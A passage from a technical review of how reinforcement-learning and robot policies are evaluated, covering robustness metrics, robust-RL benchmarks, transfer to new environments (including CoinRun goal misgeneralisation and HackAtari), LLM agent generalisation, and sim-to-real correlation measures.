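| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% | 43.86 | 0.526 |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | 39.32 | 0.502 |

The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the clean scores correspond to 188 and 190 successes in 200 episodes. Two extra successes do not show that AVA-VLA is better in normal conditions. It is safer to conclude that only the perturbed test showed a clear difference between the two policies. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides stronger evidence of a reversal. In normal conditions, FastWAM scored 97.8% and π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action policy, scored 93.3%. When changes occurred during the task, FastWAM scored 70.1% and π0.5 scored 73.8%.

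A weak policy can have a high retention ratio because its denominator is small. In the table, OpenVLA-OFT does worse than AVA-VLA in both conditions but has a slightly higher ratio. The effect is larger in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Under changes made before the episode, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, falls from 63.8% to 38.6%, a ratio of 0.61, while FastWAM falls from 97.8% to 55.9%, a ratio of 0.57. By this measure π0 is more robust, yet FastWAM completes more tasks with or without the perturbation. In the extreme case, a policy that can do only one very easy task out of eight, but does it under any conditions, has a perfect ratio of 1.

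The difference between the two success rates can also mislead, because a policy that starts lower has fewer points to lose. UniVLA loses fewer points than AVA-VLA but has the lowest success rate of the four policies in both conditions. Readers need both success rates, from which they can calculate either the difference or the ratio.

The ratio also requires a score with a meaningful zero, which success rates have but many returns lack. In a simulated reaching task, the return is the negative of the distance to the target. A policy that scores −1 normally and −2 under perturbation has a "retention" of 2, as if it had improved. Chen, Hu and colleagues avoid this by rescaling returns so that a fixed low reference becomes 0 and a high one becomes 100. For this task, the low reference is a random policy's return of −8.42, and the high one is 0, the best possible return. The two results become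 88 and 76, and the ratio is 0.87.

### The worst case at a given distance

Instead of averaging over conditions, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, report the worst result at each distance from normal. They simulated the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in 49 environments arranged in a 7 × 7 grid. One axis changes the friction and the other adds or removes up to 4.5 kilograms. The normal environment is in the centre, and the environments ρ steps away form a square ring around it. The measure is the lowest average return on that ring:

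W_ρ(π) = min J(π, M′) over all M′ exactly ρ steps from the centre

The table compares standard PPO with one setting of the paper's robust version for a robot bounding at half a metre per second. The caption calls these figures averages, although the formula takes a minimum.

| Policy | Centre | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 11.3 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Robust version | 14.2 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 3.1 |

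The robust version has the higher return at every perturbation size except the largest, where its return drops sharply. An evaluator who stopped at ρ = 2 would have chosen it, even though it does much worse than the other policy at the next size.

The choice of distance measure affects the results. One step in mass is 1.5 kilograms, while one step in friction multiplies or divides it by an amount that depends on the starting value, and these steps need not be equally severe. The number of environments also grows with distance, from 8 on the first ring to 24 on the third, and each average return is estimated from 25 episodes. If a policy were equally good everywhere, the lowest of 8 estimates would still fall about 1.4 standard errors below the true value on average, and the lowest of 24 about 1.9. Part of any downward slope in the lowest return therefore comes from taking the minimum over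 more noisy estimates. Re-estimating the return in the lowest-scoring environment with fresh episodes removes this bias, as it does when selecting the best of several policies.

### The robust value and the uncertainty set

The robust value extends this idea from a ring to a whole set of environments. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule P of an ordinary MDP with a set 𝒫 of possible rules, called the uncertainty set. The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return over that set:

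J_𝒫(π) = inf J(π, P′) over all P′ in 𝒫

"Inf", short for infimum, means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum whenever one exists.

The choice of 𝒫 can determine which policy has the higher robust value. If 𝒫 contains the Go2 environments up to two steps from the centre, the robust version of PPO scores higher than standard PPO, 11.6 against 10.5. If 𝒫 extends to three steps, standard PPO scores higher, 9.0 against 3.1. Enlarging the set can only lower a policy's robust value or leave it unchanged, and if the set includes a frictionless floor, every walking policy gets the same useless score. The robust value also doesn't depend on how likely each environment is, so a condition that occurs once in ten years counts as much as one that occurs every morning. An evaluator therefore needs a reason for the boundary, such as the heaviest load the robot will carry or the range of friction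 on the floors where it will work.

Sampling error aside, a grid test usually overstates the robust value because the true worst case may lie between grid points. Learned adversaries can search for worse conditions, and certificates can give a guaranteed lower bound on that value.

Another difficulty arises from the way algorithms calculate the robust value. Many use a version of the Bellman equation, which works out the value of each state from the states that can follow it. In the robust version, described by Chen, Liu and colleagues, the worst possible transition follows every action:

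Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ inf E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the worst-case return after taking action a in state s. The equation allows a different worst case at each step. Suppose a robot has to push a crate and then lift it, and the crate is either light or heavy for the whole episode. A light crate slides too far during the push and a heavy one slips during the lift, so the robot loses 10 points either way. Under the equation, the crate can be light during the push and heavy during the lift, so the predicted loss is 20 points. This is right for disturbances that can change from step to step, such as gusts of wind, but too pessimistic for an unknown constant.

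### Seventeen robust algorithms under one protocol

Developers of robust algorithms tend to choose their own tasks and test on the disturbances they had in mind, so their published results are hard to compare. Chen, Hu and colleagues put 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones into one library. Some learn online, by acting in a simulator, and others offline, from a fixed record of past behaviour. In the main experiments, the researchers trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the policies and ran each policy for 20 episodes per condition. They paired the episodes by using the same evaluation seed throughout.

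The study covers 273 perturbation configurations. The main comparison uses 220 of them to test 20 of the algorithms on running, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Most of these 220 configurations change one physical quantity at a time, such as gravity or motor strength. Another 44 compare different sources of perturbation on Hopper, and the remaining nine include the combined tests.

In the main comparison, the robust algorithms scored higher than the standard ones at all four levels of perturbation severity. Both groups got worse as the perturbations grew, and the robust algorithms' average advantage shrank from 10.3 points on the rescaled scale at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest.

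These differences also overstate what the robust methods themselves contribute. Each robust algorithm modifies an ordinary one, and some had a better starting point than others. Chen, Hu and colleagues separate the two effects by also comparing the algorithms with their own base algorithms where a match was available:

| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
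|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, disturbed training environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, altered or added data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, model that generates possible futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

The bottom row is the clearest case. Its three methods all build on an offline algorithm called IQL. They beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points but IQL itself by only 2.5, with an interval that includes zero, so most of their apparent robustness came from starting with IQL.

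Even the gains over the base algorithms may come partly from longer training rather than from the robust methods. Two of the three methods behind the top row trained for about five million steps, while their base algorithm, PPO, trained for two million. Chen, Hu and colleagues used these training lengths because the methods' inventors had. On the running tasks, DR-SAC trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%. The mildest test level changes them by exactly 10%, so only the stronger levels test DR-SAC outside its training range.

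### Claimed targets and measured strengths

Robust algorithms are usually meant to protect against a particular kind of perturbation. DR-SAC targets changes in dynamics, and ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an opponent that tampers with the policy's observations, targets errors in observation. In the Hopper tests, each performed best among the online algorithms on its own target. But DR-SAC also performed best on delayed actions and ATLA-SA-PPO on disturbed actions, which neither was designed for. Among the offline algorithms, the best performer varied with the source of perturbation.

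A method's claimed target is thus some guide to its strengths, but a poor guide to the full range of perturbations it can handle. In the main comparison, too, the types of method that model changes in dynamics did best under those changes. But someone worried about delays would have missed DR-SAC if they had read only the methods' descriptions. The Hopper ranking also comes from a single simulated robot, and Chen, Hu and colleagues say that it depends on the task and on the perturbation chosen to represent each source.

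### Combined perturbations

Real robots rarely face one problem at a time. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline algorithms, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, under several perturbations at once. For Hopper, they adapted conditions from earlier work on humanoid robots: changed friction, mass and motor strength, pushes to the body, noisy motors and delayed commands. For Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object to a goal, they combined changed dynamics with sensor noise, irregular timing and a displaced goal.

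Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. Delay alone reduced Hopper's score by about two-thirds, since a balancing robot often falls when a correction comes late. On Pusher, moving the goal reduced the score by about a quarter. The combined condition was worse than any of its parts, and both algorithms fell below half of their normal scores. The Pusher ranges are extreme. A link of the arm can weigh up to 32 times as much as normal, and the damping in a joint can rise 1,800-fold, so a failure at these ranges does not show that ordinary errors would add up in the same way.

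*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a larger drop when two changes are combined. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.6% of episodes under one change and 94.2% under the other. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed in about 0.696 × 0.942 = 66% of episodes with both present, but it succeeded in 12.5%. Four other policies succeeded in at least 70% of episodes under each change alone, and in between 9.2% and 12.9% under both.

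Five quite different policies all succeeded about one time in eight, which is suspicious because the test has eight tasks. Combining the changes may have made seven of the tasks practically impossible. The benchmark's creators checked their 1,648 altered tasks by hand over six rounds, but each of those tasks contains only one change. An evaluator would want to see a person or a planning program complete the combined tasks before treating such a result as a weakness of the policies.

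### Perturbing what a robot sees

Chen, Hu and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 that had learned from demonstrations to use two arms to put a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest level of each perturbation, it kept 95% of its normal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the camera image was blurred. The size of the change to the image does not explain the damage, because blur altered the image by 13%, while a brightness change altered the same frames about seven times as much and had almost no effect.

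These ratios describe one trained network on one task. The score is based on how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not on whether they completed the task. A policy could lose points for reaching the battery along a different path, or score well and still fail to insert it.

Chen, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with π0.5 on the LIBERO tasks. Averaged over three severities, the policy kept 76.8% of its clean success rate when the brightness changed and 34.4% under motion blur. The blur average depends heavily on which severities are included, since the policy kept 67.0% at the mildest, 35.6% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest, where the blur spread each point over 15 pixels.

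## Measuring transfer to new tasks and environments

Suppose the walking robot trained in simulation on floors of moderate grip, carrying loads of up to 4 kilograms. To predict how it will do on other floors and with other loads, an evaluator first needs a way to describe the environments it might meet. Researchers usually describe them as a family of Markov decision processes, with one member for each value of a context c:

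M_c = (S, A, ρ_c, R_c, P_c)

The states and actions are the same throughout the family, but the context can change where episodes start, what earns reward and how the world responds to an action. For the robot, c is a pair of numbers, friction and load. For a video game, it might be the random seed from which a program builds a level, or the colours of the characters. *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower family in which only the dynamics differ. A hidden parameter, such as the wind direction or the length of a limb, stays fixed during each episode. No single state reveals its value, so an agent can only infer it from how things move.

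The evaluator then splits the contexts into a training set and a held-out set with no member in common. The usual measure of zero-shot transfer, the generalisation gap, is then:

Gap(π) = mean of J(π, M_c) over training contexts − mean of J(π, M_c) over held-out contexts

In Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, the gap was 2.2 for agents trained on 10 mazes and zero for those trained on 10,000. As with robustness scores, readers need both averages, because a policy that fails immediately in every environment also has a gap of zero.

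A policy may also score lower on held-out contexts because they are harder than the training contexts. A random split makes the two sets about equally hard if there are enough contexts, but a hand-picked held-out set may not be comparable. Training a second policy directly on the held-out contexts can help, because its score roughly indicates what the algorithm can achieve there.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and unfamiliar states

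If a robot trained with loads between 0 and 4 kilograms, a test at 3.1 kilograms is interpolation, even if training never included that exact load, and a test at 7 kilograms is extrapolation. New combinations of values seen in training fall somewhere between the two, such as a heavy load on a wet floor when every heavy load in training came with a dry floor. A random split of the contexts mostly tests interpolation, so a small gap between training and test performance on such a split is weak evidence about how the policy will perform at 7 kilograms.

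A policy can also meet unfamiliar situations without any change of context, because its own habits take it through only a small part of the states an environment contains. Littman, in *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms*, compares this with ordinary machine learning:

| Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning | How an evaluator produces the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | States the policy reaches by its own actions | Let the policy play |
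| Interpolation | States it could reach but normally does not | Force several random actions, or hand over control in the middle of a person's game |
| Extrapolation | States that ordinary play cannot produce | Edit the game, for example by removing the enemies |

The main example is Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. A DQN agent seemed to dodge the enemies skilfully, but tests suggested that it had memorised a path instead of learning to avoid enemies and look for unfilled lines. More training made the overfitting worse, but starting training episodes from random positions helped a little.

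Littman also measures the difference between the return the network predicts and the return it gets. Large errors went with low returns, so the prediction error can serve as a warning that a policy is in an unfamiliar situation. It can also show that a policy badly misjudges a situation in which it still performs well, which the return alone would not show.

If a policy will only ever play the ordinary game, failing in a state that can't occur in that game isn't a practical problem. But the failure is evidence against a broader claim, such as that the agent has learned to avoid enemies.

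### Transfer with further learning

Everything so far concerns a frozen policy. If training continues in the new environment, the evaluator compares two learning curves, one for a policy pretrained elsewhere and one for a policy that starts from scratch. Researchers summarise the comparison in four ways:

- The initial advantage is the difference in score before any training in the new environment.
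- The time to threshold is the amount of new training needed to reach a chosen score.
- The final performance is the score at the end of training.
- The transfer ratio is the area under the pretrained policy's learning curve divided by the area under the other one. Some researchers subtract 1, so that 0 means no benefit.

These measures can disagree. In this invented example, a robot that can already walk on flat ground learns to climb stairs, and the figures are success rates:

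| Millions of steps on stairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on flat ground | 30% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| From scratch | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Pretraining gives an initial advantage of 30 points but a final performance 15 points lower, perhaps because the robot never quite loses its flat-ground gait. The pretrained robot reaches a threshold of 40% in one million steps, while the robot trained from scratch needs two million. The robot trained from scratch reaches 80% in three million steps, but the pretrained one never does. Adding up the five scores in each row to approximate the area gives a transfer ratio of 280 / 240 = 1.17, which favours pretraining. But if both robots stay at their final level until ten million steps, the ratio falls to 730 / 780 = 0.94.

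The pretrained robot is therefore the better choice when there is time for only one million steps on the stairs, but not when there is time for four million. The threshold and the length of the experiment should be set in the plan, because an experimenter could choose either afterwards to favour one of the robots. The comparison also depends on whether the step count includes pretraining. If the robot spent five million steps on flat ground only to prepare for the stairs, it took six million steps in total to reach 40%, compared with two million for the robot trained from scratch.

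Some methods adapt without changing any parameters. In the system of Raileanu and colleagues, a ready-made policy acts for the first few steps of an episode. One network condenses those steps into a short description of the dynamics, a second predicts which policy would get the most reward under those dynamics, and that policy finishes the episode. The agent gets a single episode in each new test environment. A reader could reasonably call this either zero-shot transfer or very fast adaptation, so a report should state how much experience the agent gets in the new environment.

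### CoinRun, Procgen and the moved coin

Atari games, as released, offer little that can be held out for testing. CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2019, solved this by generating its levels with a program. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to collect a single coin at the far right. An episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. Procgen followed in 2020 with 16 generated games, including CoinRun. These games vary the layouts, the backgrounds and the look of the objects.

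Generated levels made the generalisation gap easy to measure. Littman reports that, in an experiment on CoinRun levels of medium difficulty, DQN generalised to new levels, but less well than PPO. The DQN agents had trained for 20 million steps and the PPO agents for 50 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

However, a generator varies only what its designers programmed it to vary, and in CoinRun the coin was always at the far end of the level. Langosco, Koch and others (2022) trained agents on normal levels and then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they ran to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to argue that procedural generation may not be enough to expose such failures.

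In goal misgeneralisation, a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal. If the coin is always at the end of the level during training, reaching the coin and reaching the end earn the same reward, so the score doesn't show which goal the agent learned. Held-out levels from the same generator also have the coin at the end, so an agent with the wrong goal can have a generalisation gap of zero.

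Even after someone moves the coin, the success rate alone doesn't show why a policy fails. Suppose two policies each play 100 levels with moved coins. Policy A reaches the far end in 90 of them and picks up the coin in 30, because it happened to lie on the way. Policy B gets the coin in 30 levels and dies in the other 70 while heading for it. Both have a success rate of 30%, but A needs training levels in which the coin is not always at the end, whereas B needs more practice with obstacles. An evaluator can tell them apart by recording both whether the character survived the obstacles and whether it got the coin in each level.

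Moving the coin shows that the agent has learned a wrong goal, but not which one. The agent might be heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Distinguishing the two would require further changes to the level, like those used to test explanations of a policy's behaviour.

### Simplified Atari games

HackAtari makes deliberate changes of this kind to the Atari games that most researchers already use. The 2024 version had 50 variations on 16 games. By the time of the 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues, it had more than 224 on 33 games.

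The software changes a game by overwriting its memory while it runs. To freeze the opponent in Pong, it writes the paddle's previous height back into memory whenever the ball travels towards the agent. Finding the right memory cell takes some investigation, because Pong stores the opponent's height in two places. Delfosse and colleagues found that changing one has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

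Blüml and colleagues tested DQN and three of its variants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), along with PPO, IMPALA and several agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the full image. They downloaded trained versions of most of the pixel-based agents but trained the PPO agents themselves. Each type of agent played 30 episodes of every version of a game, without further training.

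The human volunteers practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives inconsistent participant counts. According to an appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, but the results section gives 134, with at least eight per game.

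These are seven of the 15 games, with the score on the original before each arrow and the score on the variation after it:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
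| Pong, opponent frozen | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| River Raid, shooting restricted | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, the study first subtracts what random button presses would score in each version:

Change = [ (M′ − R′) − (M − R) ] / |M − R|

M and M′ are the player's scores on the original and the variation, and R and R′ are the corresponding scores from random play. Random play in Pong scores −20.6 in both versions, so the change is −85% for PPO, −10% for IMPALA and +55% for people. By this measure, as noted earlier, IMPALA's performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 variations, while people's scores rose on 13. The other pixel-based agents lost more than IMPALA.

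One of IMPALA's ten drops, in Bowling, is doubtful. Its score rose from 45 to 62, but this counts as a drop because random play scored 90 in the easier version. The study's random score for ordinary Bowling is also odd: it gives 63, while the earlier work it cites gives 23.

A more general problem is that the researchers picked 15 variations on which most agents did worse and they expected people to do at least as well as before. The study therefore shows that such failures exist across many games and algorithms, but "10 out of 15" is not an estimate of how often IMPALA would fail on a randomly chosen simplified game.

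### Are people a fair comparison?

The volunteers were beginners. After losing three-quarters of its Breakout performance, IMPALA still scored 76 to their 10. The study compares how much each player's score changes, and beginners have more room to improve. They also played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of their improvement may be due to practice rather than the game becoming easier. Having half of them play the variation first would have separated the two effects.

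The human participants may also have known what had changed, whereas the agents were not told. The questionnaire asked participants to identify the modification, but the sample information page for Freeway states that all cars are stopped.

The human averages are also imprecise. The 95% intervals for the two versions are separate in only 6 of the 13 games where scores rose. The same people played both versions, so comparing each person's two scores might show differences that the overlapping intervals obscure. Still, the rises in Boxing, Breakout and Pong are small compared with the spread between players.

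Not every variation was easier than the original game. People did worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, possibly from fatigue, and slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars. In the smaller 2024 study, human scores also fell in a version of Boxing with one of the player's arms disabled. But most of the agents' failures are on other games, and stopping the traffic is unlikely to make Freeway harder to cross.

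The more serious objection is that people already know a lot before they start. They have seen roads, and they know that a boxer who changes his shirt is the same boxer. Training a network on only one version of Boxing gives it no way to learn that colour is irrelevant. This objection matters if the comparison is meant to show that reinforcement learning is a poor way to learn. It matters much less if the question is whether a particular trained policy is reliable when something changes, because the policy still fails.

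Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels are a partial test, because their designers have supplied some of this knowledge. One type, which sees the objects as plain masks, scored 96 in Boxing with either colour. It scored 12 in Pong with the frozen opponent, while ordinary PPO scored −15 after training five times as long. But none of the object-based agents scored anything in Kangaroo without enemies, so knowing about objects helps mainly when the game's appearance changes.

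Kangaroo is a special case. The player is a mother kangaroo climbing towards her joey, and she can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also takes away the easy points. Delfosse and colleagues ran the control that such cases need, by training new PPO agents directly on each variation:

| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation |
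|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent frozen | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, PPO can learn the variation, so the low middle score is a failure of transfer. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO learned nothing even after training on the variation for 10 million frames. A score of zero in these two games is not evidence of a shortcut in particular, because an agent that had never seen the original game would also have scored zero. People completed both games without difficulty, but PPO found no reward to learn from.

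### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents. The model reads a description of the situation, writes a command such as "open fridge", reads the result and continues. The language model is the policy, and it has already learned from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning starts. A high score in an environment not used in that training may therefore reflect an ability the model already had. Evaluators need to test the base model in the same environment, before reinforcement learning, as a control.

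Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran this comparison with two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model in one of five text environments and tested it in all five, averaging over eight attempts at every task. The table gives the change from the base model's score in points:

| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
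|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items, as in Minecraft) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training raised scores by an average of 46 points in the training environment and about 3 points in the other four. The averages for those four include large gains and losses. Training on BabyAI raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but lowered the larger model's from 28.6 to 10.3. Testing only one model size could therefore have led to a wrong conclusion about whether training in grid worlds helps with shopping tasks.

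Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the larger model trained only on the easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones, which use the same commands and the same kind of page, rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer between environments to differences in their interfaces and in the background knowledge each requires. Training on several environments, in sequence or mixed together, gave better results overall, but it leaves fewer unseen environments to test transfer on.

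Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, are more pessimistic. In their preliminary experiments with several environments, scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. Their main study trains an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of four environments and tests it on the other three, with three seeds. How well the model transferred depended more on how much information each state of the training environment contains, and how much planning its tasks need, than on how similar the environments look. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than training on household chores did, although the chores and the laboratory involve similar kinds of action.

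Four environments are very few for a claim about two features. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which Liu and colleagues added small amounts of irrelevant text to the states during training. This left the task unchanged, and transfer to other environments consistently improved.

The base-model control shows whether scores in unseen environments changed, but not whether reinforcement learning caused the change. Practice with any kind of multi-step task might have had the same effect. A supervised control can test this by training the same base model to copy successful examples from the same training environment, then testing it in the same unseen environments. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Huan and others, in which reinforcement learning preserved more general ability than supervised training. That comparison used single question-and-answer tasks, so its result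 may not carry over to agents that act over many steps.

Most agents go through both supervised training and reinforcement learning, which complicates measuring transfer. In the researchers' own experiments, the Llama model could hardly ever complete a laboratory task, so reinforcement learning had too few successes to learn from. They first gave it supervised training on expert demonstrations from the laboratory, mixed with the model's own runs of the shopping and household tasks. This protected its performance in those three environments during later reinforcement learning elsewhere, but reduced its performance in environments that the supervised data did not cover. An agent's score in a "new" environment can therefore depend heavily on whether that environment appeared in an earlier stage of training, which developers don't always disclose.

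*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, though for a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent and does not act itself. Reinforcement learning on command-line data alone, applied after general supervised training, raised the model's command-line score from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three kinds of environment that the reinforcement learning did not include: from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 in external tool use.

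The paper attributes this to general knowledge of how environments behave. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and the starting model had never been trained to predict environments. The model may have quickly learned what kind of answer the task requires, which would help equally in all four. Supervised training on the same command-line data would show how much of the gain comes from first exposure to the task and how much from reinforcement learning.

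## Judging real-world performance from simulation and physical trials

Physical trials are slow because someone has to reset the objects, watch the robot and record the result every time. Developers therefore do most of their testing in simulation. They then need to know how much performance a policy loses when it moves from the simulator to a real robot and, separately, whether simulated scores predict real ones well enough to choose between policies. If a simulator halved every policy's success rate, its scores would be too low, but the best policy would still score highest.

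### Performance lost on hardware

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and on the real robot:

Gap(π) = J(π, M_sim) − J(π, M_real)

Gaps arise because simulators only approximate friction, contact, lighting and texture, and a policy may depend on details that they get wrong.

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, measured such gaps with a system that builds a simulated copy of a real scene from one video. They trained policies by imitation on simulated demonstrations, then ran them on a two-armed robot (YAM) and a single-armed one (DROID). Some training sets contained only copies of the real objects, while others added nine variants of each. The table gives success in simulation before each arrow and success on the robot after it:

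| Robot and task | Copies only | With nine variants |
|---|---|---|
| YAM, put pot on stove | 85% → 91% | 100% → 99% |
| YAM, stack dishes | 83% → 39% | 92% → 43% |
| YAM, throw away trash | 97% → 0% | 97% → 28% |
| DROID, stack dishes | 80% → 88% | 88% → 96% |
| DROID, store marker in drawer | 20% → 4% | 60% → 20% |
| DROID, throw away trash | 8% → 0% | 48% → 20% |

The same training method produced one policy whose success rate did not drop between simulation and hardware and another whose rate fell from 97% to zero. Adding variants raised the real success rate on the YAM trash task from 0% to 28%, but the simulated rate stayed at 97%, so a developer who looked only at simulation would have seen no improvement. The researchers also chose the saved version of each policy that did best in simulation, which slightly inflates the simulated scores and therefore the gaps between simulated and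 real performance.

The gap between simulated and real success rates can also be negative. The team fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0.5 on demonstrations of the marker task. With simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in 60% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones. With real demonstrations, it succeeded in 20% of simulated trials and 60% of real ones, so the simulated results rank the two policies in the wrong order.

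### Correlation and rank violation

To find out whether a simulator predicts real performance, researchers run several policies in both settings and compare the two lists of scores. Let xᵢ be the real score of policy i and yᵢ its simulated score, with averages x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and near 0 when there is no linear relation.

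Researchers use the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to measure how much real-world performance is lost by choosing the wrong policy, which correlation does not measure directly. For each policy, they find every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real score among those pairs, or 0 if there are none. MMRV is the average of these values over all policies.

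Suppose policies A, B and C have real scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and simulated scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5. The simulator ranks A first but reverses B and C, whose real scores differ by 0.1. The largest violation is 0 for A and 0.1 for both B and C, so MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.07. The correlation is 0.79. If B's real score had been 0.75, the same reversal would have given an MMRV of about 0.17, because the real scores of B and C would have differed by 0.25.

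Correlation and MMRV don't show whether a simulator underestimates every policy's success rate. On SimFoundry's dish-stacking task, three policies trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials, but in only 64%, 34% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.88 and MMRV is zero, even though the simulated rates are on average 47 percentage points too low.

### Recent validation studies

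Recent studies have validated several kinds of simulator. Ranawaka and colleagues used scenes reconstructed from video, as did *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026). *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the physics engine with a learned world model, a network that generates video. The policy chooses an action from an image, the world model generates the next image from that action, and the cycle repeats for 30 seconds. GPT-4o then rates task progress in the video from 0 to 5. Jeon and colleagues compared the results with the leaderboard of RoboArena, a network of laboratories that test policies on real robots.

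*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators with the same real robot. The tested policies in all four studies learned mainly from demonstrations.

| Study | Policies | Tasks | Trials | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranawaka and colleagues | 3 or 5 per task | 7 | 25 per policy and task | 0.911 (mean over tasks) | 0.018 |
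| Sato and colleagues | 3 | 2 | 15 per policy and task | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Those in RoboArena | 4,186 simulated | 0.989 | Not given |
| *A Practical Recipe*, best simulator | 5 | 9 | 5 real and 20 simulated per policy, task and type of change | 0.785 (mean over types) | 0.030 |

World models make errors, such as letting an object vanish from the robot's hand. A pass-or-fail score would count these as policy failures, so Jeon and colleagues give credit for progress made before the video goes wrong. They also report a Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, of 0.970 with the graded score and 0.922 with a pass-or-fail score. Evaluating all eight policies took about 100 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

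The lowest correlations come from the study that made the hardest comparison. Most validation studies compare overall scores, but *A Practical Recipe* checks agreement separately for each type of perturbation:

| Simulator | Appearance | Object layout | Wording of instruction | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | Not tested |
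| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

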